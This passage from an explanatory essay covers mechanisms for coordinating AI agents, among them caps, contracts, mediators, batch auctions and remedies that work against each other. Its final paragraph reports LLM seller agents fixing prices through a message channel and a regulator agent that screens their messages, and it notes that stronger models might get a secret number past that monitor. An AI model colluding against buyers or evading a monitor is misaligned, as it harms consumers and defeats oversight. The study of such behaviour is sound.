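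Caps can also protect groups that keep losing. Lee and colleagues suggest allocation caps or priority queues if agents for well-resourced users monopolise scarce slots such as appointments, but they haven't tested either. Such a rule can reduce the number of jobs that get finished. In the queue for a graphics processor where A and C shut out B, a rule could require every agent to finish its first stage before any agent started its second. B would get its turn, but nobody would finish a job in the 20 cheap hours, whereas the alliance of A and C finished two. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on how useful a half-finished job is.

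A principal can evade a cap on each agent by running more agents, so the cap has to apply to the principal. Lee and colleagues also warn that turn-taking may work for a small group but break down in a large one, as agents learn to get in first by flooding the communication channels.

### Contracts and mediators

In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents can change their own incentives if they can make binding promises. With the payoffs from before, suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 whenever the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 3. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 but owes 2.1, which leaves 2.9. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2.1 and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant. It is also strictly dominant under Willis and colleagues' contract, in which each agent keeps less than 60% of its reward and gives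 away the rest.

The difficulty is enforcing the contract. Each agent would rather not pay once the other has cooperated, and an agent that expects not to be paid has no reason to cooperate. The agents therefore need a court or platform to enforce payment, or an account that holds the money in advance. Whoever enforces the contract must also be able to tell who cooperated, which is easy when cooperation is a recorded payment and much harder when it is effort put into a shared task.

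*CoopEval* (2026) tests contracts and mediators on language-model agents in social dilemmas. A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it, and the agents know its full plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other acts for itself, delegating and defecting earn the same. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and the agents don't have to pay each other, but each must trust the mediator to follow its plan.

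Someone still has to find a good contract or plan, so in *CoopEval* each agent proposes one and the group chooses by approval voting. The benchmark also includes repetition and reputation, which don't change the payoffs of a single round but let agents respond to one another's past behavior. With repetition, the agents must not know which round is the last, and with reputation, they change partners every round.

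### Spreading out agents that choose alike

Many agents that crowd one resource would willingly go elsewhere if they knew where the others were going, so a charge or a contract may be unnecessary. A mediator can recommend an action to each agent. If no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

At the El Farol bar, the mediator could draw 60 of the 100 names at random each week. The people drawn find room, and the others stay home because any one of them would be the 61st customer and make the bar crowded. If a good evening is worth U, each person expects to gain 0.6U a week, compared with nothing in the equilibrium where all 100 go with the same probability. Madmon and Tennenholtz apply the idea to the two firms that must match formats. A shared coin toss decides which format both use, so each firm expects 4 and the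 total is always 8.

Sometimes a way of telling agents apart is enough. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, different numbers helped agents spread across two servers. Network software has long used a similar method, in which programs whose messages collide wait a random time before trying again.

Recommendations fail when agents do better by ignoring them. If a navigation app told half of Pigou's drivers to take the slow road, any one of them could save almost half an hour by ignoring it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent told to cooperate still does better by defecting. These cases require a change to the payoffs.

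### Taking away the prize for speed

A batch auction removes most of the advantage of being first in a latency race between trading firms. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. Everyone has until the end of the interval to react, so a lead of ten microseconds matters only if the news arrives just before the deadline, which happens about one time in 10,000. If a seller fails to cancel an outdated offer in time, competing buyers bid the price up towards the share's new value, so the seller loses little.

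Aquilina and colleagues calculated what investors would save without latency races, but there is little field evidence on very frequent auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading. Because this happened during the pandemic sell-off, a simple comparison of trading before and after is weak evidence of the change's effect.

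Evidence from an older rule change in Israel favours continuous trading. *Market Microstructure and Securities Values* (Amihud, Mendelson and Lauterbach, 1997) found that share prices rose by about 5.5% when the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange moved shares from a single daily auction to one followed by further trading. Investors evidently disliked waiting a day to trade. This is a good argument against slow auctions, but it doesn't apply to auctions held ten times a second.

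Some exchanges have added delays instead. If every message were delayed equally, the fastest firm would still arrive first, so exchanges exempt certain orders. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that did not apply to some of the orders offering to trade. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay protected the firms posting those orders but raised trading costs in the wider market. When only one exchange changes its rules, it can shift the harm to other exchanges. Exchanges also have little reason to end the race for speed, because they earn money by selling faster connections and data.

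### Remedies that work against each other

Making agents more diverse reduces overload when average demand is below capacity but makes it more frequent when demand is above capacity. Diversifying the agents before a charge has reduced their demand may therefore make overload more common, while doing so after the charge could almost eliminate it.

A rule that helps agents cooperate can lower total welfare when the agents are sellers. Suppose ten agents sign a contract to pool their payoffs. In a commons, they stop overusing the resource and nobody loses. In a market, the same contract makes them cut output as a single seller would, so buyers lose more than the sellers gain. If production harms bystanders, though, the lower output benefits them, possibly by enough to outweigh the net loss to buyers and sellers. The operator of a platform that offers enforceable contracts to all its agents therefore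 needs to know who is outside the contract.

Shared signals carry the same risk. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment used a rotation known as the "phases of the moon" to decide which firm would submit the lowest bid. The rotation spread the firms across contracts, just as the weekly draw spreads out the bar's customers, but it made buyers pay more.

Information meant to help customers can help sellers instead. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping buyers would find better deals. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, and argued that publication had made it easier for firms to see when a rival cut its price.

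Agents that share a server could use a message channel to agree on how to split it fairly, but sellers can use one to fix prices. In one run by Huang and colleagues, all three sellers charged 15 from the first round and wrote to one another about avoiding price wars. A platform could monitor the channel instead of closing it. In a separate test, a regulator agent blocked every message that seemed to contain a number, and in ten runs the other agents never passed on a secret number. Those agents ran on GPT-4o mini and had not agreed on a code in advance, so a stronger model, or sellers that had dealt with each other before, might get a number past the regulator.
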